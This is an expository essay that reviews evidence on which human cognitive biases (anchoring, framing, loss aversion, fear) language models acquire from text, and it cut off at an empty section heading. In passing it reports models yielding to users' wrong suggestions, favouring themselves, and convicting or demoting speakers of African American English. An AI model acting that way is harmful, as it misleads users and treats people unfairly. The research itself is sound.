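# Which Human Cognitive Biases Language Models Learn from Text

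## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn to generate text from enormous collections of writing, most of it by people, and they make some of the same mistakes people do. Psychologists have long catalogued such mistakes as cognitive biases, and since about 2022 researchers have run the classic experiments on models too. Psychologists explain some human biases by what words mean and bring to mind, and others by fear, arousal or some other state of the body. Because a language model has no body, this raises the question of whether the cause of a bias in people predicts whether a model will show it.

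In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated it. When the wheel gave 10, the median estimate was 25. When it gave 65, the median estimate was 45, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap. Psychologists call this pull of an earlier number on a later estimate anchoring.

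The other example is a frightened person who refuses a good bet. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants 20 rounds in which they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. Someone who bets every time ends with $25 on average, compared with $20 for someone who never bets, according to the magazine Discover. Healthy participants bet in only 58 percent of rounds. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion bet in 84 percent and earned more, an average of $25.70 compared with $22.80, according to *Baba Shiv*, an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Patients with damage elsewhere in the brain behaved much like the healthy participants.

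Nobody frightened the participants in that study, so the role of fear is an inference. Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, did induce fear. Before each block of trials, they warned 41 students to expect either painful or painless electric shocks, regardless of their choices, and then let them invest money in a lottery. The threat of pain lowered the average share invested from 54.5 to 50.8 percent in the first half of the experiment and from 48.7 to 44.0 percent in the second. The drop is modest, and the students had only rough information about their odds, so the example needs both experiments. The same team also showed financial professionals a chart of either a crashing or a booming market. Those who saw the crash reported more fear and invested 45 percent of their money in an asset with a positive expected return, compared with 58 percent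 for those who saw the boom. When Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann, in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, showed the charts to students, they found no effect on investment and no systematic emotional reaction.

Which of these errors should a system trained only on text reproduce? Anchoring is the most obvious candidate, because a number in the question is as available to a model as to a person. On one common account, the number works by bringing related content to mind, and a large body of text records links of that kind. Errors caused by fear are a less obvious candidate, because fear seems to require a body and some prospect of pain. But frightened people write, and other people write about them, so a model could perhaps learn the connection between fear and caution from text alone.

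### What makes these errors biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or consistent preference. Systematic errors lean in a predictable direction, so they do not cancel out. The standard is equally necessary, because without one we could not distinguish an error from a difference of opinion.

For anchoring, the standard comes from probability theory. Let W be the number on the wheel and Q the true percentage. The wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so P(Q | W) = P(Q), and learning W should not change one's beliefs about Q. The bias is the gap between the estimates of two groups who had the same evidence but saw different numbers on the wheel, not either estimate (25 or 45 percent) on its own.

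The frightened person is a less simple case, since refusing a bet with a positive expected return breaks no rule of rationality. Someone who dislikes risk enough can turn down the coin toss every time and remain perfectly consistent. What consistent preference forbids is a change of choice when nothing relevant to the choice has changed. Van Well, O'Doherty and van Winden (2019), in *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, use the term "incidental" for emotions that have no bearing on the decision at hand, and they make the point with a little algebra. Suppose that waiting for a shock adds some unpleasantness f to a person's situation. The safe option is then worth U(safe) + f and the risky one U(risky) + f, and when the person compares them, f cancels. Fear can alter the choice only if it alters how the person values the money or weighs the odds, and the standard economic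 models give incidental fear no such role. People seem to give it one anyway. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, found that people who had watched a horror film had a certainty equivalent 27 percent lower than people who had not. (A certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person regards as just as good as a gamble.)

In both cases, the evidence of bias is that responses differ between two conditions when, under the standard, they should not. The same test applies directly to models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compare a model's answers to a neutral control prompt with its answers to a treatment prompt that contains the biasing element. To test for anchoring, they ask the model what allocation it would choose for some purpose. In the treatment prompt, they first ask whether it intends to allocate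 more than 74 percent. They subtract the average control answer from the average treatment answer and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means the answers shifted in the expected direction, and a score near zero means there was no systematic bias.

### How a model gets from text to answers

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words, built to match the distribution in real language as closely as possible. The model works through a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023), for example, ChatGPT completed "After lunch, I will need to get back to" with "work". After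 the researchers established that the day was Saturday, it completed the sentence with "my weekend plans".

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, has the model assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and computes a penalty equal to −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens). It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across the whole corpus. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

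That penalty does not reward good judgment. If people tend to write low estimates after low numbers, a model that does the same will predict their text better than a model that reasons flawlessly. Resnik goes further, arguing that hidden mental processes produce human text, so a model that approximates the text very well has probably captured important parts of those processes, though it need not have. He is mostly concerned with social prejudice, but the argument applies generally, and it is the main reason not to treat models' lack of a body as settling the question.

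A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training on instructions with good responses, on human ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or on tasks with checkable results. Many assistants also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. This matters for experiments on bias because a model that writes out a calculation may avoid an error it makes when answering immediately.

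### The sorting hypothesis

Call a bias language-based if word meaning, association or inference from wording explains it in people, and body-based if emotion, arousal or another bodily state does. The sorting hypothesis is the prediction that models trained on text show the language-based biases and lack the body-based ones. (Psychologists disagree about which explanation fits which bias, and some biases may have more than one.)

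Suri and colleagues came close to this prediction in 2023. They reasoned that a language model should show human biases if patterns in language at least partly produce them, but not if the biases stem from cognitive and emotional processes largely separate from language. They also saw how this distinction might fail. For example, talk of mortality rates might make people averse to a loss, and that aversion might make them avoid the option. If the wording and the avoidance occur together often enough in text, a model could learn to respond to the wording by avoiding the option, without any aversion. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that machines acquired human heuristics while acquiring human language. On that view, there is little reason to expect models to lack the body-based biases.

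A single clear example of either of the following would refute the strict version of the hypothesis. The first is a language-based bias that doesn't appear in a model able to do the task. (A model too weak to understand the question would also show no bias, so its result wouldn't count as evidence.) The second is a body-based bias that does appear, in the human direction and by more than chance variation allows. A looser version, that language-based biases are more common or stronger in models than body-based ones, could be true despite a few exceptions, so testing it requires comparing many biases.

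Researchers have to sort the biases by cause before testing models, using evidence from people. Otherwise no result could count against the hypothesis, because a researcher who finds a supposedly emotional bias in a model can always decide that it was linguistic all along. Suri and colleagues reason somewhat like this. They found four effects in ChatGPT, including the tendency to overvalue what one already owns, and suggested that language may therefore help produce these effects in people. That may be true, but they are inferring the human cause from the model's behavior, so the same finding cannot also test whether a bias's cause in people predicts its presence in models.

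### Three things that "the model has the bias" can mean

The weakest of the three is a behavioural match, in which the model's answers shift as people's do. Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human participants to think of a random number and then estimate how many books a bartender in Memphis owns. With random numbers between 10 and 20, the mean estimates were about 21 for ChatGPT and 22.5 for people. With numbers between 100 and 200, they were about 106 and 80.5. These results are a behavioural match, but they don't show what produced the shift in either case.

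A stronger claim is that the model shifts for the same reason as people. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes a case where the behaviour is similar but the cause may differ. The tested models favoured themselves much as people do, yet the paper argues that they lack the drive to protect an identity, which is part of the usual explanation in humans. It points instead to a learned association between the self and good things. If that is correct, the models have learned by association a bias that is motivational in people.

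Finally, a model may only be describing how people would shift. Any competent model can report that frightened people gamble less, just as a calm psychologist can, but this only shows knowledge of the bias. A questionnaire does not always separate such descriptions from behaviour. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models in the first person how winning or losing money would feel, to get each model's own ratings rather than its forecast of a user's feelings. They do not take the ratings as evidence that the models feel anything. First-person wording also may not keep human reports of feelings out of the answers, since models learn from text full of them.

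Descriptions of a bias can also affect a model's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, had ChatGPT-4o accept or reject coin-toss lotteries after showing it the abstract of a paper on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The model's choices implied a ratio of about 1.79 after an abstract reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, and a ratio of 1.04 after one reporting 1.07. But they had told the model to use only the information provided, so it may just have been choosing as the people in the paper would.

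Another of their experiments is harder to explain away. They told ChatGPT-4o and a second model, Qwen, that two invented currencies had equal value and that people chose, for example, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. We can't infer from this which currency people like, since 28 is more than 26. When asked for their own preferences, the models still tended to prefer guaranteed payments in the currency that people had chosen.

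The sorting hypothesis is about how a model behaves, so a model's ability to describe fearful people accurately does not refute it. If a model's choices change as a frightened person's would, the lack of an inner state resembling fear does not confirm the hypothesis.

### What "from text alone" requires

A clean test of what a model learns from text uses a base model, but most published tests use assistants. Suri and colleagues tested ChatGPT, and only one of the ten models in Marks and Vollberg's study was a base model. An assistant's answers also reflect the people who rated its responses and the company that decided how it should behave. ChatGPT gave such noncommittal answers to questions about money that Suri and colleagues had to move their experiments to other subjects. It also initially failed a famous puzzle in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than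 a bank teller. One of the team posted the failure on social media, and the next day ChatGPT got the puzzle right. The team suggested that human feedback may have been the reason. An assistant may therefore have lost biases it had after pretraining, or gained others since. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes. Itzhak and colleagues trace bias patterns mainly to pretraining, while Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, trace a different set of biases largely to post-training.

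Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so experimenters must phrase the task as a text to complete or, as Gupta and colleagues did, read the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. Marks and Vollberg's base model gave 4,626 usable ratings, but 191 of them merely repeated the sum of money in the prompt. Removing these made little difference to their result. In an anchoring experiment, though, a model that merely repeated the anchor would appear to have an extremely strong bias.

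Base models are also sometimes trained on text written by other models. Gupta and colleagues found that four of five base models rarely gave in to misleading cues in a prompt, such as a user's wrong suggestion. The exception was the base version of Qwen2.5, whose developers had used post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues say that this may explain the exception but that their comparison cannot test it. Even a corpus written entirely by people will contain psychology textbooks and published experiments, including the wheel of fortune experiment and the answers people usually give. When training data contains a test or its results, researchers call this contamination. A base model can then match human behaviour on a famous problem because it has learned that problem, which is learning from text but hardly the kind that the hypothesis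 is about.

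## Sorting human biases by what causes them

The sorting hypothesis requires knowing what causes each bias, and only experiments on people can show this. The most convincing evidence comes from intervention. Researchers can use a drug to reduce bodily arousal, or study people with damage to brain regions involved in emotion, and check whether the bias disappears while the wording of the task stays the same. They can also reword the task, but the result is harder to interpret because new wording can change people's emotions as well as the information they receive. Correlations are weaker evidence because they don't show what caused what. If cautious people sweat more, the sweating may have made them cautious, or the thought of losing may have caused both.

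### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman attributed their wheel of fortune result to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the number they have seen, move towards a more plausible answer and stop too soon. In another demonstration, they gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time and adjusted upward from that partial product.

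In 1997 the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. When asked whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller than a large number of metres, a person considers whether it might be that tall and recalls information suggesting that it is. That information is still easy to recall when the person estimates the height, so it pushes the estimate up. In their experiments, an anchor for the gate's height moved estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. If the number alone caused the effect, it should have moved both equally. In later work, they asked people to compare the average price of a German car with a high or a low figure. People who had seen the high figure were then quicker to recognise words associated with expensive cars. However, Harris and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had failed to replicate one of the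 theory's key results.

A number may also act as an anchor without any comparison. Wilson and colleagues (1996) found that students who copied out pages of large numbers later gave higher estimates of how many of their fellow students would get cancer. Brewer and Chapman (2002) found this effect fragile.

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2001) revived adjustment as an explanation for a narrower class of cases, those in which people supply the starting number themselves. For example, many people who work out when George Washington became president start from 1776, which they know is too early, and move forward. When asked how they had reached their answers, participants often described adjusting from a starting number of their own, but rarely from one that an experimenter had supplied. Adjusting takes effort, and in later experiments people adjusted less when they had been drinking or had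 to hold something else in memory.

So alcohol can enlarge an anchoring effect, but that does not make anchoring an emotional bias. Adjustment fits neither category, because it depends on how long a person keeps adjusting the estimate, not on associations or feelings. When people are given a number with the question, as in the wheel of fortune experiment, association is the better supported explanation, so the sorting hypothesis predicts that a model will show the bias.

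### Framing

The standard test of framing is a choice between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 people. One group reads that Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group reads that 400 people will die under Programme C, while Programme D has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that in the original 1981 experiment, about 75 percent of the first group chose A over B, and about 75 percent of the second group chose D over C.

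The effect is real, although those percentages overstate it. A meta-analysis of more than 40 similar studies found that 63 percent of choices went to the sure gain and 41 percent to the sure loss. Kühberger puts the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.60). A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries gave almost the same figure.

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation is prospect theory, which describes how people value outcomes. Their later version gives a gain of x the value x^0.88 and a loss of x the value −2.25x^0.88. If we ignore the theory's separate treatment of probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure option has the higher value. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain loss of 400 people is worth about −439 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth about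 −418, so the gamble has the higher value.

The factor of 2.25, which represents loss aversion, multiplies both options in the loss frame and cancels out of the comparison, so the reversal comes from the curvature of the value function. Evidence about what causes loss aversion therefore does not establish what causes framing. The theory does not establish it either because, as Kühberger points out, theories of this type fit curves to choices and usually do not explain where the curves come from.

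#### Linguistic explanations

David Mandel suggested that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". On that reading, Programme A saves at least as many people on average as the gamble. Likewise, if "400 people will die" means at least 400, Programme C is at least as bad on average as D. Someone who reads the options this way can choose both A and D without inconsistency, because A and C are no longer the same programme. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* summarises Mandel's experiments as showing that the classic effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people interpret the numbers. However, Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found framing effects after removing the ambiguity.

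A listener may also learn something from the speaker's choice of words. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003) found that people were more likely to call a cup "half full" if it had started out empty, and that listeners drew the matching inference about its history. Sher and McKenzie later developed the idea, and Kühberger applies it to the disease problem, arguing that speakers tend to mention a property when there is more of it than they expected, so "200 people will be saved" implies that 200 is a good result. If listeners do make this inference, it seems harsh to call the effect an error.

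The sure option also leaves out the other 400 people, whereas the gamble states both of its outcomes. Kühberger reports that adding "and 400 people not saved" to the sure option makes the framing effect disappear. Removing the gamble's stated chance that nobody will be saved also makes it disappear. One explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, is that people reduce the options to their gist and prefer "some people will be saved" to "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". Without "or no one will be saved", the two gists are the same, so people have no reason to prefer the sure option.

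These rewording experiments look like strong evidence that language causes the bias, but Kühberger notes that emotion also explains the results. A sure option that mentions only survivors may feel purely good, and one that mentions only deaths may feel purely bad. When the option mentions both, the feelings are mixed, which removes the emotional reason to choose or reject it.

#### Emotional explanations

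The best-known evidence for emotion as a cause of framing effects comes from brain imaging. In one experiment, 20 participants received a sum such as £50 and then chose between a gamble and a sure amount, which the experimenters described either as keeping £20 or as losing £30. Participants gambled on 42.9 percent of trials in the "keep" version and 61.6 percent in the "lose" version. The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain often associated with fear, was more active when participants chose in line with the frame, by taking the sure amount in the "keep" version or gambling in the "lose" version.

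If the amygdala produces the framing effect, people without a working one should not show it. *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion* (Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues, 2010) tested 34-year-old twins on the same task. Both had Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that had calcified the amygdala on both sides of their brains. The twins gambled 15 and 18 percentage points more often in the loss frame than in the gain frame. The difference averaged 22.6 points in 20 healthy women, and both twins were well within the normal range.

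A study of two patients cannot rule out a modest reduction, and because the condition is present from birth, other brain regions may have taken over. Earlier work had found higher arousal in the loss frame, but Talmi and colleagues did not measure the twins' skin conductance (a measure of sweating, and so of arousal), so the twins may have had an emotional reaction that did not depend on the amygdala. Still, this result and a later imaging study both remove much of the support that earlier imaging gave to the emotional account. In the later study, Kühberger reports, brain activity during choices that followed the frame resembled brain activity at rest. He concludes that neuroscientific evidence does not yet show which explanation is correct.

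Experiments on animals are evidence against explaining framing by language alone. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained starlings to expect either one pellet of food or seven, then let them choose between a key that always gave four pellets and a key that gave two or six with equal probability. Four pellets is a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven. The starlings' preferences shifted much as people's do, so sensitivity to a reference point evidently does not require words. But the starlings had experienced different amounts of food, whereas the two groups in the disease problem differ only in what they have read, so the causes may differ.

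Risky-choice framing therefore has no agreed place in the sorting, but attribute framing is easier to place. This is the effect of describing one property in opposite ways, such as calling ground beef 80 percent lean or 20 percent fat. Kühberger reports that most researchers explain it by the label's good or bad associations, and that it shrinks or vanishes when people can try the product. Attribute framing is probably the clearest language-based bias after anchoring.

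### Loss aversion

The case for a bodily cause is stronger for loss aversion. *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion* (Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, 2018) defines the bias with the same kind of value function, in which a gain of x is worth x^ρ and a loss of x is worth −λx^ρ. The exponent ρ captures ordinary attitudes to risk, and λ is the extra weight on losses. A person accepts an even chance of winning G or losing L when G^ρ > λL^ρ. If ρ = 1 and λ = 2, they risk losing $10 only if they could win more than $20. Researchers can estimate ρ and λ separately to test whether a treatment changes the weight on losses or only the general taste for gambling.

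De Martino, Camerer and Adolphs (2010) found no loss aversion in two patients with amygdala damage, though matched controls had it. The patients still responded normally to the size of a reward, according to *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion*, so they had not lost interest in money. The twins, however, kept their framing effect. Together, these results suggest that loss aversion and the framing effect have different causes, as expected from the cancelling of λ, but the evidence comes from four patients in total.

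Studies of healthy people support the same conclusion. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge describe an experiment with 30 young adults in which people with a higher λ showed more arousal after losses relative to gains. When participants used a strategy for regulating their emotions, both their loss aversion and their physiological responses to losses fell. Another study, with 22 participants, found that people who were better at sensing signals from inside their own bodies were more loss averse. Among 260 young adults, those who had more trouble identifying their own feelings were less loss averse.

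The most direct test used propranolol, a beta-blocker that reduces bodily arousal by blocking noradrenaline receptors. In *Determinants of Propranolol's Selective Effect on Loss Aversion*, Sokol-Hessner, Lackovic and colleagues (2015) gave 47 young adults the drug on one occasion and a placebo on another, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Propranolol reduced loss aversion without changing risk attitudes or the consistency of choices. The wording of the gambles was the same throughout, so this result fits a body-based explanation.

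But the reduction depended on participants' initial loss aversion and on their body mass index, which affects the effective dose. Effects that depend on the characteristics of participants are easier to find by chance. *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, a systematic review, reports that this trial found no direct effect of the drug, only one that appears after taking dose into account. Another propranolol trial in the review did find a decrease in loss aversion, and the review concludes that both trials imply that the drug makes people less sensitive to the size of a loss. The review also reports that the stress hormone hydrocortisone, given alone, had no effect on decisions involving losses. An anxious temperament doesn't seem to matter much either. In a study of 48 people cited by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, those with generalised anxiety disorder were more averse to risk than healthy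 participants but no more averse to losses. If a bodily state causes loss aversion, it must be more specific than stress or fear.

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion requires emotional brain regions. One imaging study with 16 participants found that activity in value-representing regions tracked both gains and losses, with no distinct contribution from the amygdala. *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion* treats the question as open and attributes the conflicting conclusions to differences in tasks and procedures.

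The other dispute is about how general loss aversion is. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, using different data, found a mean of 1.31. In three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans in total, about half were willing to accept gambles with a negative expected value. The surveys also found that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. This may explain part of the difference from earlier evidence, most of which came from students and laboratory volunteers.

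Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge accept that the average varies with the setting, but argue that stable differences between individuals remain and that the bodily evidence explains these differences. This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, though it is less useful for testing a model, because a model with λ close to 1 might lack a human bias or might resemble the half of Americans who also lack it.

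We should not assume that the endowment effect (valuing a thing more because one owns it) and status quo bias (preferring whatever is already in place) belong in the same category as loss aversion. Economists have often used loss aversion to explain both, but Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, points out that they have other explanations, including inertia. He thinks the evidence for loss aversion from risky bets is better, though only under certain conditions, such as when the stakes are material.

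### Fear, anger and signals from the body

The threat of electric shocks and the horror film in the first section both made people more cautious. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that anger does not, so not every unpleasant, agitated state makes people more cautious. As *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding, frightened people move towards the safe option and angry people towards the risky one, whether the emotion arises naturally or an experimenter induces it. *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* reports the same contrast for choices described as gains. Later meta-analyses support the direction of both effects, according to Tak and colleagues, but the results vary from task to task.

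Lerner and Keltner's explanation is a slightly awkward fit for the bodily category. They argued that angry people tend to see events as certain and under their control, while frightened people tend to see them as uncertain and outside their control. Arousal is high in both states, so it cannot be the whole explanation. A sense of certainty or control is a judgment that people can put into words. The effect still counts as body-based here because an emotion explains it in people, but it is a weaker example than the propranolol result.

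Fear also seems to act on loss aversion in particular. Tak and colleagues cite work in which fear unrelated to the decision increased λ. In *Emotion-induced loss aversion and striatal-amygdala coupling in low-anxious individuals*, the amygdala responded more strongly to the size of a possible loss after participants saw an emotional face than after they saw a neutral one. But the change in the amygdala did not predict how much an individual's loss aversion changed, so it is hard to say that one produced the other.

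The somatic marker hypothesis, a more ambitious theory from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues, holds that people need bodily signals to choose well. Most of the argument about it concerns the Iowa Gambling Task. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Participants start with a loan of $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money over time because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money over time. In the original work, healthy participants began to sweat before reaching for a losing deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, did not develop this response and kept choosing the losing decks.

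This argument depends on the sweating coming before the knowledge. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) repeated the task with more detailed questions about the decks and found that participants who were choosing well usually already knew which decks were better, so the sweating may have followed from the knowledge. Ho and colleagues describe the resulting view that bodily responses often accompany or follow what people know, and are not the only cause of good choices. They also mention evidence that IQ predicts performance better than emotional intelligence does.

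This objection removes a reason to think that a system without a body must choose badly, but it does not apply to the propranolol trial, which changed the body directly. The Iowa task also does not test a bias in the sense used here, since choosing the bad decks is poor learning and not a response to something irrelevant. Bodily signals can evidently improve or worsen decisions. In Shiv and colleagues' coin-toss experiment, patients with impaired emotional responses earned more than healthy people.

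### Hunger and fatigue

The most famous claim that hunger affects decisions comes from a study of parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, whose working day had two food breaks. At the start of each session, the judges ruled in favour of about 65 percent of prisoners. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65 percent after the break.

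A serious problem with the study is that the order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to succeed, tended to be heard last before a break. Andreas Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will finish each session with a run of refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce a good part of the decline without any effect of hunger. The original team also did not measure how hungry or tired the judges were. If the effect is real, it is body-based almost by definition, but the evidence for it is so weak that we can learn little from a model's failure to show it.

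### Thinking in a foreign language

The foreign-language effect shows most clearly how hard it is to separate wording from emotion. Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) gave people the disease problem in either their native language or one they had learned later. The framing effect appeared in the native language but largely vanished in the foreign one. Participants were also more willing to accept favourable bets with a possible loss when they read about them in the foreign language. Costa and colleagues (2014) found similar effects on framing and on choices involving losses. But using a foreign language did not improve performance on reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, as it should have if it made people think more carefully in general.

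The usual explanation is that words learned in a classroom carry less feeling than words learned in childhood, which would support an emotional cause for both biases. But a foreign language also weakens a reader's associations with words and makes shades of meaning easier to miss. Someone reading "200 people will be saved" in a second language may never consider that it could mean "at least 200", or may miss what the choice of "saved" implies. The same result would then support a linguistic cause.

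The two explanations are compatible. The word "die" may cause bodily arousal in a reader, and the arousal may change the choice, so language would be the first cause and the body the second. To sort a bias, we need to know whether it survives without the bodily step. Lesion and drug studies test this, and the main evidence for framing comes from the pair of twins. The last column below shows what the sorting hypothesis predicts for a model trained only on text.

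| Bias | Rival causes in people | Strength of the evidence | Predicted for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on a number in the question | Selective accessibility; plain number priming; insufficient adjustment | Very reliable effect; good but disputed evidence for association | Present |
| Anchoring on a starting point of one's own | Insufficient adjustment, which depends on effort | Moderate | **No agreed place**; no clear prediction |
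| Attribute framing (lean or fat) | Associations of the label; feelings about it | Mostly positive evidence for the effect; association is the favoured cause | Present |
| Risky-choice framing (saved or die) | Reading of numbers; speaker's choice of words; omitted outcomes; emotion; curved value function | Very reliable effect; no cause established | **No agreed place**; present if linguistic, absent if emotional |
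| Loss aversion in risky bets | Arousal and the amygdala; general valuation; features of the setting | Moderate for a bodily contribution, from small studies; size and generality disputed | Absent or weak |
| Endowment effect and status quo bias | Loss aversion; inertia | Cause disputed | **No agreed place**; depends on the cause |
| Caution after fear, risk taking after anger | Emotion, through arousal or through judgments of certainty and control | Direction fairly well supported; varies by task | Absent |
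| Harsher rulings when hungry or tired | Bodily depletion; order and length of cases | Weak | Absent, but a poor test |

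## How a bias can pass from human writing into a model

The predictions in that table assume that a model can acquire a bias only if text contains the cause of that bias in people. This assumption may be wrong when the cause is fear, since a model might learn from written accounts that danger leads to caution. Training on text could produce a human-like bias in at least five ways, each of which would lead to a different pattern of results.

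### Word associations

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found early evidence that human biases can pass from text into a model. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. The researchers scored each word by taking its average similarity to a set of pleasant words and subtracting its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones. Flowers scored higher than insects, as they do in tests of people's automatic associations. Using the same approach, they also found racial and gender stereotypes, along with facts about which careers have more women.

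Resnik argues that the training objective makes such results unavoidable, using the word "nurse" as an example. Working in health care is part of what the word means. Nurses also often wear blue at work, which is true and harmless. A nurse is statistically likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would be wrong to use that fact at a party to guess which guests are nurses. In a corpus, all three are facts about which words occur together, and a model reduces its training penalty by learning all of them. The same applies to errors of judgment, because a corpus doesn't label associations as irrelevant to the question at hand.

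He also doubts that post-training can remove the biases a model learns in pretraining. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, describe a case that supports him. Several models described African Americans favorably when researchers asked about them directly. When the only cue was a speaker's dialect, the same models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes.

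A bias caused by associations should depend on the content of the problem. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested this with newly written syllogisms, so that the models could not have seen the answers. Many people accept that if all students read and some people who read write essays, then some students write essays. Far fewer accept that if all students read and some people who read are professors, then some students are professors, although both arguments have the same invalid form. The models made the same mistake, and every one of them was more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. When the syllogisms used nonsense words, so that the conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable, some models still responded to the logic, while others called nearly every argument valid.

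### Imitation of recorded choices and reactions

People write down their choices and reactions in reviews, diaries and forum posts, and a model that predicts such text well has to continue it roughly as the writer would have. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested whether ChatGPT shares the human tendency to remember and pass on some kinds of information more than others. In each transmission chain, a laboratory version of the telephone game, ChatGPT summarised a story, then summarised its own summary, then summarised the result again. The researchers ran five chains for each story, using material from five earlier experiments on people.

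ChatGPT kept the kinds of content that people had kept. From a story about a girl's flight to Australia, it retained more of the bad events than the good ones, and it mostly presented ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, as negative. The effect was largest for threats. Given statements about a running shoe, ChatGPT kept the warning that the strap could cause sprained ankles and tended to drop the remark that the fabric might smell. The estimated gap in the share of content retained was 0.523 for threats and 0.117 for negative events in the flight story.

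Psychologists often explain these biases by evolution, because overlooking a danger does more harm than overlooking good news. ChatGPT did not evolve under that pressure. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that it learned the biases from its training text, which already contains them because people with the same biases chose what to write, keep and repeat.

The result for threats is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task said that a friend wanted to buy the shoe, and a warning about injuries is the most useful thing to tell that friend, especially for an assistant trained to be helpful. The flight story does not have this problem, but *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* found that emotions stayed stable in ChatGPT's retellings. That study also counted newly invented material, whereas Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured only what survived from the original,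 so ChatGPT may keep the bad events and add other content that balances them.

In one of the experiments, people at first favoured details that contradicted a gender stereotype, and stereotypical details gained the advantage only later in the chain of retellings. ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first step. If it had learned how people retell stories, it should have favoured the contradictory details at first too. The result would make more sense if stereotypical statements were simply more common in the training text, so the bias looks like word association.

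If a model learns a bias by imitation, the bias will match what people write, which may differ from how they behave in experiments. Because fiction exaggerates, a model that learned about fear mainly from thrillers might make more timid choices than any group of human participants in an experiment.

### Textbooks and folk psychology

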